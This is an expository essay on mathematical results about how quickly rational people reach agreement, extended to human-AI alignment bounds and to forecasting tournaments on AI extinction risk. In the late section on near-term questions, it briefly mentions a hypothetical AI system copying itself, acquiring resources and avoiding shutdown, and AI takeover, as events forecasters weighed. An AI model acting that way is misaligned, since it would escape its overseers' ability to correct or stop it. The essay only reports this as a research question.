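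Aaronson proved that a Bayesian dialogue, in which two people take turns stating their posteriors, produces this kind of agreement after at most 1/(δε²) messages. With ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is 1,000 messages. With both at 1/4, it is 64, few enough for an hour's conversation. He remarks that the world would be very different if any two people could agree that closely and reliably on the probability that global warming will raise sea levels by 30 cm by 2100.

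The proof follows one quantity, the average square of the latest credence. The average covers every state of the world, weighted by the prior.

1. Ruth states a credence. Over all the states in which she would state that number, Paul's next credence averages out to the same number, by the adding-up step in Aumann's proof.
2. If Paul's credence varies around hers, its square is higher on average than the square of hers. For example, if she says 50% and he is equally likely to move to 40% or 60%, the average square rises from 0.25 to 0.26. The rise equals the average squared gap between them, here 0.1².
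3. As long as they differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average by more than δε².
4. No credence exceeds 1, so the average square can't either, and there is room for at most 1/(δε²) such rises.

This calculation doesn't depend on the number of states. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's limit grows with the number of groups in each person's partition, and someone who knows 10,000 yes-or-no facts can have 2^10,000 groups. Aaronson's limit is 1,000 messages however much the two people know. For a claim with a known prior p, the same argument gives a lower limit, because the average square starts at p² or higher and can't end above p. With a prior of 10%, the limit falls from 1,000 messages to 90.

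The long dialogues in which Ruth repeats 1/n and Paul repeats 1/(n + 1) are consistent with this. With n = 100 they take 99 rounds to agree exactly, but their credences are only a hundredth of a percentage point apart the whole time.

However, the guarantee allows failure with probability δ. Aaronson conjectures that in some cases, guaranteeing approximate agreement in *every* state would take a number of bits proportional to n. He also found it hard to prove anything for people whose shared prior is badly wrong, since the true state may be one they both consider extremely unlikely. Ruth and Paul may be in such a state if Ruth's secret is something almost nobody expected.

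### Saying only "high" or "low"

A credence stated to many decimal places can carry a lot of information, so a few messages might contain many bits. Aaronson addressed this problem by limiting speakers to three possible messages. He imagined an onlooker, Charlie, who shares the speakers' prior and hears everything they say but has no private information, so both speakers can calculate his credence. A speaker says "high" if their own credence is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise.

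Suppose Ruth and Paul share a prior of 10%. Her test raised her estimate to 40%, and his separate evidence lowered his to 4%. Each had only two possible findings, one for the claim and one against. With ε = 0.1, Ruth says "high", because 40% is well above Charlie's 10%. Charlie now moves to 40%, and Paul, who combines her finding with his own, moves to 20%. Paul says "low", from which Ruth infers his finding, and she moves to 20% too. They have both reached the full-information posterior after one word each.

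For coarse messages, Aaronson's upper limit is 3,072/(δε²) messages, or about three million when ε = δ = 0.1, though he didn't try to reduce the constant. If the speakers instead state rounded credences with a little random noise added, 2,000 messages of 12 bits each are enough. That is 24,000 bits in total, about as much as a page of plain text. Coarse messages therefore don't prevent people from agreeing, but they can leave people agreeing on a worse answer, as in the example with biased dice.

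Two people can sometimes agree sooner by sending one message each than by taking turns stating their credences. In one of Aaronson's examples, Ruth and Paul each hold a long list of plus and minus signs, and the effect of each sign depends on its neighbours in the other person's list. Each credence they state reveals a sign that settles their present disagreement but creates a new one of the same size, and this continues for almost 1/ε² messages. Instead, each could send a single message listing about 24 signs (for δ = 0.1), with random errors that become more frequent towards the end. The errors weaken the effect of each successive sign, so no large disagreement arises when the lists stop. For small ε, this is faster because they share less information.

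Larger groups need more messages. If N people can speak only to their neighbours in a network, and the two people farthest apart are d links from each other, the limit is proportional to Nd²/(δε²). For a hundred people in a ring, d is 50. If they all speak through one coordinator instead, d is 2 and the limit is 625 times lower.

### Working out what a message implies

When Ruth announces a credence, Paul has to identify the states in which she would have announced it. If a state consists of 10,000 yes-or-no facts, there are 2^10,000 states, a number with over 3,000 digits, which is too many for any brain or computer to go through one by one.

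Two people could avoid the work by ignoring their evidence and both saying "one third", but that would not be an honest agreement. To exclude it, Aaronson requires that a referee with unlimited computing power, who knows the true state and reads the whole transcript, be almost unable to tell ideal reasoners from people imitating them. He then describes how to imitate ideal reasoners by random sampling.

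1. Before the conversation, Paul draws a large number of imaginary states that fit what he knows.
2. For each of these, he draws the same number of states that Ruth would consider possible if it were true. For each of *those*, he draws states that he himself would consider possible, and he adds one such level for every message they plan to exchange.
3. When Ruth states a number, Paul estimates what she would have said in each imaginary state and gives more weight to states where she would have said something similar.
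4. His new credence is the weighted average over the states he drew first.

The speakers also add random noise to their numbers. Without it, a tiny sampling error could change a credence from "medium" to "high", and the referee would notice.

The amount of sampling doesn't depend on how many facts there are, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). With ε = δ = 1/2, Aaronson's method takes more than 2^36,864 steps, a number with over 11,000 digits. Each step draws one state or evaluates the claim in one state. The result is only an even chance that the parties' estimates come within 50 percentage points of each other. With ε = δ = 0.1, his formula gives a number of steps with about 30 billion digits.

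Aaronson replies that the first workable method for a problem is often hopelessly slow and that later ones improve on it. He also thinks his method needs so much computation because his imitators can't use what they have already heard when they draw samples, which real people probably can to some degree. Both points are fair, and one slow method doesn't prove that every method is slow, but they leave open whether a fast one exists. His conclusion that complexity "is *not* a major barrier to agreement" has good support for messages but little for computation.

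His method also assumes that each person can draw realistic samples of what the other might know. Aaronson calls this the one assumption that seems debatable, and defends it the way Aumann defended the assumption that people know each other's partitions. Like Aumann's assumption, it is hard for Paul to meet when Ruth's evidence is secret, and a faster computer would not help him.

### Blaming the common prior

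After ruling out complexity as the explanation for persistent disagreement, Aaronson questioned the assumption of a common prior. He writes that before the research he would have blamed either complexity or at least one party's dishonesty, irrationality or indifference to truth. He came to think it a mistake to model people as identical reasoners who later had different experiences. He argues that Sunday school lessons partly set five-year-olds' priors over religions, rather than giving them evidence for updating a shared prior.

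He also asks what could fix a prior that every rational being must share. Human genes can't, because the same reasoning would require an extraterrestrial to share the prior. One mathematical proposal assigns higher probability to experiences that a shorter program could generate, but a program's length depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language. He also objects to Hanson's idea of a pre-prior, arguing that Ruth can calculate what she would think with Paul's prior without having any reason to think it.

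These arguments have some force, but they don't depend on his work on complexity. His argument by elimination is incomplete because computation could still be a cause of disagreement. In Hanson's result on limited reasoners, disagreement even comes from computation, in the form of different views about people's average errors.

### Many people, many questions and no common prior

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how much more communication and computation agreement takes without a shared prior. It concerns AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human intentions and values. In its model, N agents, some human and some AI, must agree on how good each outcome is in M tasks. Each agent has its own prior, and each task has D possible states.

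In Nayebi's procedure, the agents exchange messages until their posteriors could all have come from one prior. They then adopt that prior and follow Aaronson's procedure for groups. The total number of messages is at most proportional to MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²). An earlier version, Nayebi (2025), *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, gives a bound of D + 1/(ε²δ²) for two agents and one task. Both bounds grow with D, the number of states, which Aaronson had eliminated from his. If a state consists of 100 yes-or-no facts, D is about 10³⁰, and sending that many messages at a billion a second would take 40 trillion years.

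Nayebi also proved lower bounds on what any procedure needs in the worst case. Some problems require at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. The table shows how the bounds change when one quantity grows tenfold.

| Tenfold increase in | Lower bound | Upper bound: finding a prior | Upper bound: agreeing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (M) | × 10 | × 10 | × 1,000 |
| Agents (N) | × 100 | × 100 | × 10,000,000 |
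| States per task (D) | no change | × 10 | no change |
| Precision (ε from 0.1 to 0.01) | × 2 | no change | × 100 |

In a narrower class of procedures, agents first construct a common prior, and no message shifts the probabilities too abruptly. For this class, the lower bound also includes D multiplied by a measure of how far apart the priors are.

One step in Nayebi's proof of the upper bound is doubtful, namely that disagreement always soon leads to a message that surprises someone and splits one of their groups of states. If Ruth and Paul have pooled all their evidence and still disagree because their priors differ, no message surprises either of them, so no group splits and the procedure appears never to reach a common prior. It seems to work only when further disclosure can reconcile the priors. Even then, it may have to continue until almost nothing is private, which Ruth's secrecy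 would prevent.

Nayebi's bounds are much larger when agents have limited computing power. Even with two agents, a shared prior, one task, and ε = δ = 1/2, the estimated number of steps has about 19 trillion digits. At the same tolerances, the number of steps in Aaronson's two-person method has about 11,000 digits. Much of the increase therefore comes from a looser formula designed for any number of agents. A result on rare events is more informative. If two agents learn by random sampling and their priors differ only over a one-in-a-million state, they may need about a million samples to find the difference.

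### Calibration in place of Bayesian reasoning

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of this computation by requiring less of the reasoners. Its example is a doctor working with a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor has evidence that is unshareable in the ordinary sense because it is hard to encode, such as how a patient reacts to touch. For each patient, the two take turns stating predictions until they are within ε of each other, and later they learn the outcome.

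Instead of having a prior, each party must satisfy a condition called conversation calibration. For the model, this means that the outcome must occur in half of the cases in which the doctor said 30% and the model predicted 50% in the same round. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers and every round, and the doctor must meet the matching condition. An ideal Bayesian with a correct prior would be right on average given the entire conversation. Conversation calibration requires this given only the last two numbers, which is why efficient algorithms can enforce it for any predictive model.

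Over enough cases, two calibrated parties come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds in all but a fraction δ of the cases. This is the same limit as Aaronson's, and it follows from almost the same arithmetic. If the outcome occurs in half of the cases above, the average squared error is 0.29 for the doctor's 30% and 0.25 for the model's 50%. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 20-point gap. Each round of substantial disagreement therefore reduces the error, and because the error can't fall below zero, the number of such rounds is limited.

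The parties can each name the treatment they would choose instead of stating probabilities. After at most 1/(εδ) rounds, they agree that neither choice is worse by more than ε. This limit is 100 rounds when ε and δ are both 0.1, and it doesn't depend on the number of possible outcomes. In larger groups, it is enough for one member to be calibrated with everyone else and for everyone else to be calibrated with that member.

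This approach removes the most troublesome assumption in Aaronson's simulation, because neither the doctor nor the model has to imagine what the other might have observed. But it requires a long series of similar cases with known outcomes. Ruth and Paul could meet that condition on questions that resolve every month, but not on whether a catastrophe will happen this century. Collina and colleagues extend their limits to a single conversation, but only for Bayesians who share a correct prior.

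### When agreement is also accurate

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that Aaronson's result left open when people can reach agreement with feasible computation and when the estimate they agree on is approximately correct. Calibration partly answers both questions, since the final predictions are more accurate than either party's first ones, though they can still fall well short of the full-information posterior.

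The size of the shortfall depends on whether the two people's information has diminishing returns. Two pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and complements if each is worth more. One can measure worth by the reduction in expected squared error. If a claim has a prior of 50% and two independent test reports are each right 80% of the time, one report reduces the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.16, and adding the second reduces it only to 0.12, so the reports are substitutes. If two people each roll a fair die and want to know whether the rolls match, one roll alone is worth nothing but both together settle the question, so the rolls are complements.

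Suppose that at every point in a conversation, learning Paul's information would improve Ruth's expected accuracy no more than that of Charlie, who has only listened. Aumann's proof shows that if Ruth's and Paul's credences are common knowledge, both equal Charlie's. Learning what Paul knows would then not make Charlie more accurate, so it would not help Ruth either, and her credence must already be the full-information posterior. The argument also works for approximate agreement, because the average squared distance between Ruth's credence and the full-information posterior is at most the average squared distance between Paul's credence and Charlie's.

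Independent evidence doesn't always meet this condition, especially when the event is rare. In the earlier example, where the event had a prior of 1%, Ruth and Paul were each at 17% when their combined evidence warranted 80%. Suppose this evidence came from two separate tests, each of which detects the event 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 4% of the time. One test removes 13% of the expected squared error, and the other removes a further 40%. A negative result would have left either person at 0.2%, so their estimates differ by less than 20 points whatever the tests show. If they count any gap under 20 points as agreement, they agree before exchanging any messages.

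## 2016 to 2023: how long rational people can go on disagreeing

In a small share of conversations, two people with a common prior may still be far apart when they reach Aaronson's limit on messages. *Rational Dialogs* (Polemarchakis 2016) proves that any finite list of credences strictly between 0% and 100%, however long, could be the record of a Bayesian dialogue between people with a common prior, provided its last two entries are equal. Two such people can therefore disagree for any finite number of messages before they agree. In 2023 Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis gave a new proof that also covers lists that end while the two still differ and lists in which someone claims certainty.

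Ruth and Paul can state any sequence of probabilities until one of them is certain. Ruth can be 99.9999% sure that the claim is true in one statement and 99.9999% sure that it is false in her next. But if she says 100%, the claim is true in every remaining state where she would have said so. Paul knows that she reasons correctly, so he must say 100% too. By the 1982 convergence theorem, the two must eventually agree, but their statements so far don't show when.

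### Three quarters against one quarter

In one of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's examples, two people, here called Ruth and Paul, state their probabilities that a claim is true. Ruth says 3/4 three times, and Paul says 1/4 twice before adopting 3/4. Ruth knows which row of the grid below contains the true state, and Paul knows which column. The numbers are prior weights, marked T where the claim is true and F where it is false. They are 36 times the original weights, the two largest of which are 81/4 and 243/4. The true state is in the top left cell.

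| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Ruth's credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 27 T, 9 F | | | | | 27/36 = 3/4 |
| Row 2 | | 27 T | 9 F | | | 27/36 = 3/4 |
| Row 3 | 72 F | 216 T | | | | 216/288 = 3/4 |
| Row 4 | | | 3 T | | 1 F | 3/4 |
| Row 5 | | 729 F | | 2,187 T | | 2,187/2,916 = 3/4 |
| Paul's credence | 27/108 = 1/4 | 243/972 = 1/4 | 3/12 = 1/4 | 1 | 0 | |

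Ruth would open with 3/4 in any row, so Paul learns nothing from her first statement. His first reply rules out columns 4 and 5, where he would have known the answer.

| Statement | Speaker | Credence | Ruled out | Credence the speaker would have stated there | Weight left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth | 3/4 | nothing | | 3,280 |
| 2 | Paul | 1/4 | columns 4 and 5 | 1 and 0 | 1,092 |
| 3 | Ruth | 3/4 | rows 4 and 5 | 1 and 0 | 360 |
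| 4 | Paul | 1/4 | columns 2 and 3 | 1 and 0 | 108 |
| 5 | Ruth | 3/4 | row 3 | 0 | 36 |
| 6 | Paul | 3/4 | nothing | | 36 |

Row 2 needs no separate step, because it has no weight left once columns 2 and 3 are gone.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis built the grid backwards, starting from the last statement:

1. Begin with the top left cell alone. Neither person can divide it further, and 27 of its 36 points are on the claim, so both would say 3/4. This gives statements 5 and 6.
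2. To make Paul say 1/4 before that, add 72 points of false states to his column. Put them in a new row, where Ruth would know that the claim is false. (Row 2 is the matching row for added true states, and at this step it is empty.)
3. To make Ruth say 3/4 before that, add states to her rows until she would say 3/4 in each. Put the true ones in a new column 2 and the false ones in a new column 3.
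4. Bring Paul's three columns to 1/4 by adding states in rows 4 and 5. Then bring Ruth's five rows to 3/4 by adding states in columns 4 and 5.

Each reply rules out the states added for the previous statement, because in any of those states the person replying would have known the answer and said so. The method works for any list of credences strictly between 0% and 100%, since adding true states raises a credence and adding false states lowers it.

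### The expert who never moves

In row 1, all the weight is in the top left cell, so Ruth knows the cell from the start and nothing Paul knows could change her 75%. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call such a person an expert and the exchange a didactic dialogue. The expert repeats one number, while the other person can state any probabilities short of certainty, in any order. He must eventually adopt her number, because the two must agree and hers never changes. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis compare this to some of Plato's dialogues, in which Protagoras, for example, at first seems to move away from the answer Socrates is leading him to.

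Someone with decisive evidence who may state only her credence is in the expert's position. Her evidence doesn't have to make her certain, but it must make the other person's evidence redundant. Paul doesn't know at first that Ruth is an expert, because she might be in row 4 or 5, where she would learn the answer from his first reply. When she repeats 75%, he learns that his reply didn't change her credence, which rules out both rows.

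However, the record of a stubborn exchange doesn't show which of the two is the expert. If the record stops after four statements, those statements could also have come from a different grid, in which Paul is the expert and Ruth comes down to 25%.

The order of speaking can also decide whether people pool what they know. In an example from Polemarchakis, there are six equally likely cells:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
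|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | true | false | false |
| Row 2 | false | true | even chance |

The true cell is again at top left. If Ruth speaks first, she says 1/3, which she would not have said in row 2, so Paul can identify the cell and says 100%. If Paul speaks first, he says 1/2, which rules out only column 3. Ruth then also says 1/2, as she would have in either row, so they agree immediately on 1/2 and the exchange ends, even though their combined evidence proves the claim.

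### How unlikely a stubborn exchange is

This dialogue, like the long ones of 1982, depends on exact numbers. If the top left cell held 28 instead of 27, Ruth would open with 75.7% in the top row and 75% in every other row, and Paul would agree at once, unless both rounded to the nearest five percentage points.

Rounding does much less to remove a second difficulty, which follows from an inequality that Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet (2022), in *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors*, proved. Just after Ruth says 75%, false states hold a quarter of the weight that remains, by the adding-up step in Aumann's proof. Just after Paul says 25%, they hold three quarters of it. His statement can only remove states, so the false states can't have gained weight. The total must therefore have fallen to a third or less. The same is true of the true states when Ruth returns to 75%. (If both round to the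 nearest five points, each switch can leave at most 38% instead of 33%.)

The example has four switches between the two numbers, so its prior probability can't exceed 1 in 81, or 1.2%. Its actual probability is 36/3,280, or 1.1%, so this grid makes the exchange almost as likely as any common prior could. The same method can extend the exchange to a hundred statements with only about a hundred rows and a hundred columns, but the probability would then be less than 1 in 10⁴⁶.

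For 40% and 4%, the same inequality means that each round in which Paul says 4% and Ruth then says 40% again has a chance of at most 1 in 16. Once Ruth has opened with 40%, the chance of three such rounds in a row is at most 1 in 4,096. Small disagreements are much easier to sustain. If the two numbers are 1/10 and 1/11, the chance for each round can be as high as 90%.

One transcript can therefore be strong evidence against a common prior and sound reasoning without refuting them. If Ruth and Paul weren't listening to each other, three rounds of repetition would be unsurprising. But an onlooker should use the 1 in 4,096 figure to compare the two explanations only if the shared prior is roughly right about how often such situations arise. If Ruth and Paul both greatly underestimated the chance that she would find what she did, their long disagreement may be less unlikely than their prior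 implies.

### Exchanges without end

Di Tillio and colleagues asked which *infinite* records are compatible with a common prior. In their model, both people announce their credences simultaneously in each round, and there are countably many states. They require the whole infinite record to have positive prior probability.

For credences that stay at least some fixed distance from 0% and 100%, they found two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient. Each person's movements must add up to a finite total, and so must the gaps between the two people. It isn't enough for the gaps to shrink to zero. In one of their examples, Ruth says 50%, 50%, 42%, 42%, 38% and so on, never rising. After his first statement, Paul says 17%, 17%, 22%, 22% and so on, never falling. Both approach 31%, and each sequence would be possible for a rational person learning alone. But from the second round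 the gaps are 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, which shrink so slowly that they add up to infinity, so Ruth and Paul can't share a prior.

The restrictions disappear without the requirement of positive probability. Suppose there are states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Someone's probability that the number is odd starts at 2/3, falls to 1/3 when they learn it isn't 1, returns to 2/3 when they learn it isn't 2, and so on. The swings go on forever only in an extra state of probability zero, outside the numbered list.

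The result can disprove a common prior from the stated numbers alone, whereas the test using bets requires knowing everything each person might have learned. But the result needs an infinite record of those numbers, because any finite part of the record can fit a common prior. If the model can be any size, even an infinite exchange may be too short to reach consensus. *Learning to agree over large state spaces* gives conditions that guarantee consensus, including that people can continue talking after infinitely many statements.

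### One transcript and many

All this is consistent with Hanson's result that ideal reasoners with a common prior can't publicly foresee the direction of their next disagreement, even though Ruth is above Paul every time in the first grid until he gives in. Suppose they have 3,280 separate disputes, distributed exactly like the weights in that grid. Ruth opens with 75% in all of them. Paul then claims certainty in 2,188 and says 25% in 1,092. In those 1,092, Ruth's next answer is 75% in 360 cases, 100% in 3 and 0% in 729. Her answers there average 25%, the same as Paul's.

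So someone who has heard only "75%" and "25%" can't predict that Ruth will be above Paul again. She is about twice as likely to drop below him, and her answers average exactly 25%. Only 36 of the 3,280 disputes last through all six statements, but someone who read only one of those 36 transcripts would think the two people were refusing to listen.

The theorem about transcripts lets us choose a prior and a true state after seeing the record, however improbable that state has to be. Hanson's result concerns an average over all the states that fit what people have said so far. A common prior can therefore produce any single exchange in which people keep disagreeing, but it can't make such exchanges typical.

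Suppose instead that Ruth says 75% and Paul 25% in a thousand disputes, and that both always repeat their numbers. If about 750 of the claims turn out to be true, Paul's credences are badly wrong, and if about 250 do, Ruth's are. Collina and colleagues showed that when cases are drawn independently from a known prior, someone who updates correctly from that prior will be calibrated in every round, however the other person behaves. So at least one of the two must be updating incorrectly, whatever private information they have.

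A common prior restricts even the opinions people hold before they talk. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* gives an impossible case in which two people are always certain of opposite answers, and each is certain the claim is true half the time. Either person's opinions would be possible alone, since they average to a prior of 50%, but the two people can't both be right. Burdzy and Pitman (2019) proved more general limits in *Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions*. Two people with a common prior can't be sure in advance that one will end up above 50% and the other below. Gaps of 90 points or more can occur at most 20% of the time. If the prior is p, the average gap is at most 2p(1 − p), and it is largest when one person learns the answer and the other learns nothing. With a prior of 10%, this limit is 18 points, so gaps of 36 points or more, like the one between Ruth's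 40% and Paul's 4%, can occur at most half the time.

Testing these patterns requires many disputes that rest on separate evidence. A thousand people arguing over one claim provide only one case if everyone on each side relies on the same evidence. An investigator who collects only disputes that have lasted for years may be collecting the equivalent of the 36, and would find stubbornness in all of them even if everyone involved reasoned perfectly. To avoid this, the investigator would have to stop every conversation at the same early point, including those about to end in agreement, and predict the next answer.

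## 2022 to 2026: what happened when AI risk forecasters exchanged views

Ruth and Paul are invented, but real people who disagree as they do have spent months comparing estimates. The US-based Forecasting Research Institute organised two long exchanges between people who were worried about AI and people who were much less worried. Neither exchange brought the two sides close to agreement.

### The tournament of 2022

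The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change or biological threats. The others were superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly about political and economic events a year or two ahead. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the procedure in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024):

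1. Participants made their forecasts in private.
2. Experts joined teams of experts and superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters worked together, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise a last time.

Participants had to explain their numerical forecasts, and they wrote roughly five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped most, and the winners received cash. Urn experiments can pay people for accuracy within the hour, but a prize for accurate forecasts about 2100 would come too late to motivate participants.

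In the private stage, the median AI expert gave a 6% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points only because the experts lowered their forecasts. The superforecasters also lowered theirs, which moved them slightly away from the experts.

Moving away isn't always a mistake, since two people's pooled credence can be lower than either of their individual credences. With independent evidence, though, that happens here only if the shared prior was above 6%, which would be a surprising starting point for someone who ended at 0.38%. The experts may also have been responding to news. Karger thought they might have become less worried because they saw AI safety getting more attention, not because anyone had persuaded them. The gap narrowed, but the change was statistically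 significant only if participants' forecasts were assumed to be independent, and he didn't put much weight on it. Overall, he called persuasion "largely a wash".

Some of the debates stalled over whether an opinion is evidence at all. Karger recalled experts citing the risk estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters replying that these were just one philosopher's beliefs. In other debates, participants revised their estimates when someone pointed out a fact they had overlooked, just as people learn from evidence in the laboratory. But the agreement theorems depend on people also treating each other's stated probabilities as evidence, which participants often refused to do.

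The experts were more alarmed than the superforecasters about some risks, but not all. Both groups put the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroid impacts, at about 0.004%. For extinction from nuclear war, the experts gave 0.5% and the superforecasters 0.07%, a ratio almost as large as for AI. The groups therefore agreed where they could calculate from past frequencies and disagreed where they had to choose a starting point themselves.

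Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that the lack of movement would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when events are unlikely to embarrass them soon. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who honestly expects progress to accelerate would show the same pattern. The most worried people also overestimated how worried the others were, so to that extent the forecasts were not mutual knowledge and therefore not common knowledge.

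### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

Critics of the tournament suspected that participants hadn't engaged with each other enough, or that too few of the experts could make a good case for worrying about AI. The institute responded by running an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. In this format, opponents must show that they can describe each other's views fairly and try to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

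For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each of them to put the probability of a catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, suggested the first candidates for the concerned group.

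The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned group. The sceptics read background material on AI risk, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists. The two groups debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. In these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. Moderators led most of the calls and stepped in a few times when forum discussions became combative.

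The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse so severe that the world economy or population would stay tiny for at least a million years. The table compares the median answers with those from the tournament.

| Exchange | Less worried group | More worried group | Gap in points | Higher median ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
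| 2022, AI extinction | 0.5% → 0.38% | 6% → 3% | 5.5 → 2.6 | 12 → 8 |
| 2023, AI existential catastrophe | 0.10% → 0.12% | 25% → 20% | 24.9 → 19.9 | 250 → 167 |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI, which had become a major news story after the release of GPT-4 that March. One of these three dropped from 60% to 30%. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one now gave more weight to an AI takeover that fell short of an existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason.

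The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly, while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Five of them raised their forecasts and four lowered them (another apparent rise only corrected a typing error).

It is hard to attribute much of the convergence to the exchange, because neither study had a comparison group that followed the same news without the discussion. The organisers of the collaboration had also picked people for their extreme opinions, and such people tend to give somewhat less extreme answers when asked again, even if nobody has argued with them.

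Small changes of mind may be normal in adversarial collaborations. The 2025 journal article by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration" in its subtitle. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, which covers such projects more generally, about 34% of the scholars reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

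### Questions with answers by 2030

If the two sides disagreed about the risk of a catastrophe by the end of the century because they expected different things in the next few years, they would soon find out who was right. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for questions about near-term events, most of which would be settled by 2030. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of these and detailed forecasts on four. They estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if that event happened.

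One of the best questions participants considered was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5% on average, from 22.7 points to 21.5.

The reduction is so small partly because the sceptics didn't expect such a finding. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that the sceptics gave it about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If their forecasts were consistent, not seeing the finding would lower the estimate only to about 0.09%.

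Very low credences also can't often rise far, because a person's expected future credence must equal their present one. A sceptic at 0.1% can therefore see at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, and at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 20%, while someone at 20% can see up to an 80% chance of coming down to 0.12%. Even ideal reasoners would usually show the lopsided movement in the table, so the fact that the sceptics barely moved doesn't by itself show that they were stubborn. The sceptics had also all taken part in the tournament and knew roughly what worried experts thought, and an ideal reasoner would have allowed for those opinions before the collaboration began.

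The organisers asked about each question separately, so several surprises by 2030 might together have a larger effect than the 5%. But people may read the same result differently. If an AI system resists being switched off, a worried person may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a technicality in a test.

The concerned group's best questions were also mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI systems seek power in harmful ways. Evidence that settled one side's doubts would often not change the other side's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute gives a more general reason not to expect one decisive question. If people knew of a question that would greatly reduce their disagreement, they would probably disagree less already.

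### Similar fears on different timetables

Both sides expected AI to become very capable. The sceptics' median chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. But the two groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. Rosenberg and colleagues found a median of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

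The sceptics gave a median chance of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 out of 10.

This question differs from the main one in both its time limit and the outcomes it covers. Widening the outcomes alone doesn't seem to produce agreement, since the medians were still 1% and 32% when the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The longer period probably matters more, although the wellbeing outcome may also contribute. A 30% risk spread evenly over a thousand years comes to about 2.7% by 2100. The sceptics' 0.12% is far below that, so they presumably thought the danger would come later or that most bad outcomes would fall short of an existential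 catastrophe.

No participant will find out whether 30% or 40% was the better answer. Still, the similar figures show that the sceptics did not think AI was safe, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Karger suggested that the two sides might agree more easily on policies than on probabilities, but neither exchange tested this.

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the dispute was mainly about the longer term. The groups disagreed about how long it would take AI to far surpass humans in every relevant field, and about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction. They also disagreed about whether it would remain difficult to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger. Rosenberg and colleagues thought these differences reflected broader worldviews that were not specific to AI.

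### What later evidence adds

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts with outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all of them shorter-term. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

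These results favour the experts' view of AI progress, but they provide little support for either side's view of extinction. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their long-run estimates of risk. People who disagreed about extinction had often made similar short-run forecasts, so the outcomes were little help in judging between them. Karger compared this to trying to tell from the beginning of a curve whether it is flat or exponential.

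The scores show which 2022 forecasts were wrong, but not whether the forecasters have since changed their minds about extinction. If both sides took the rapid progress as equally strong evidence of danger, both should have become more worried, but the ratio between their odds would be the same.

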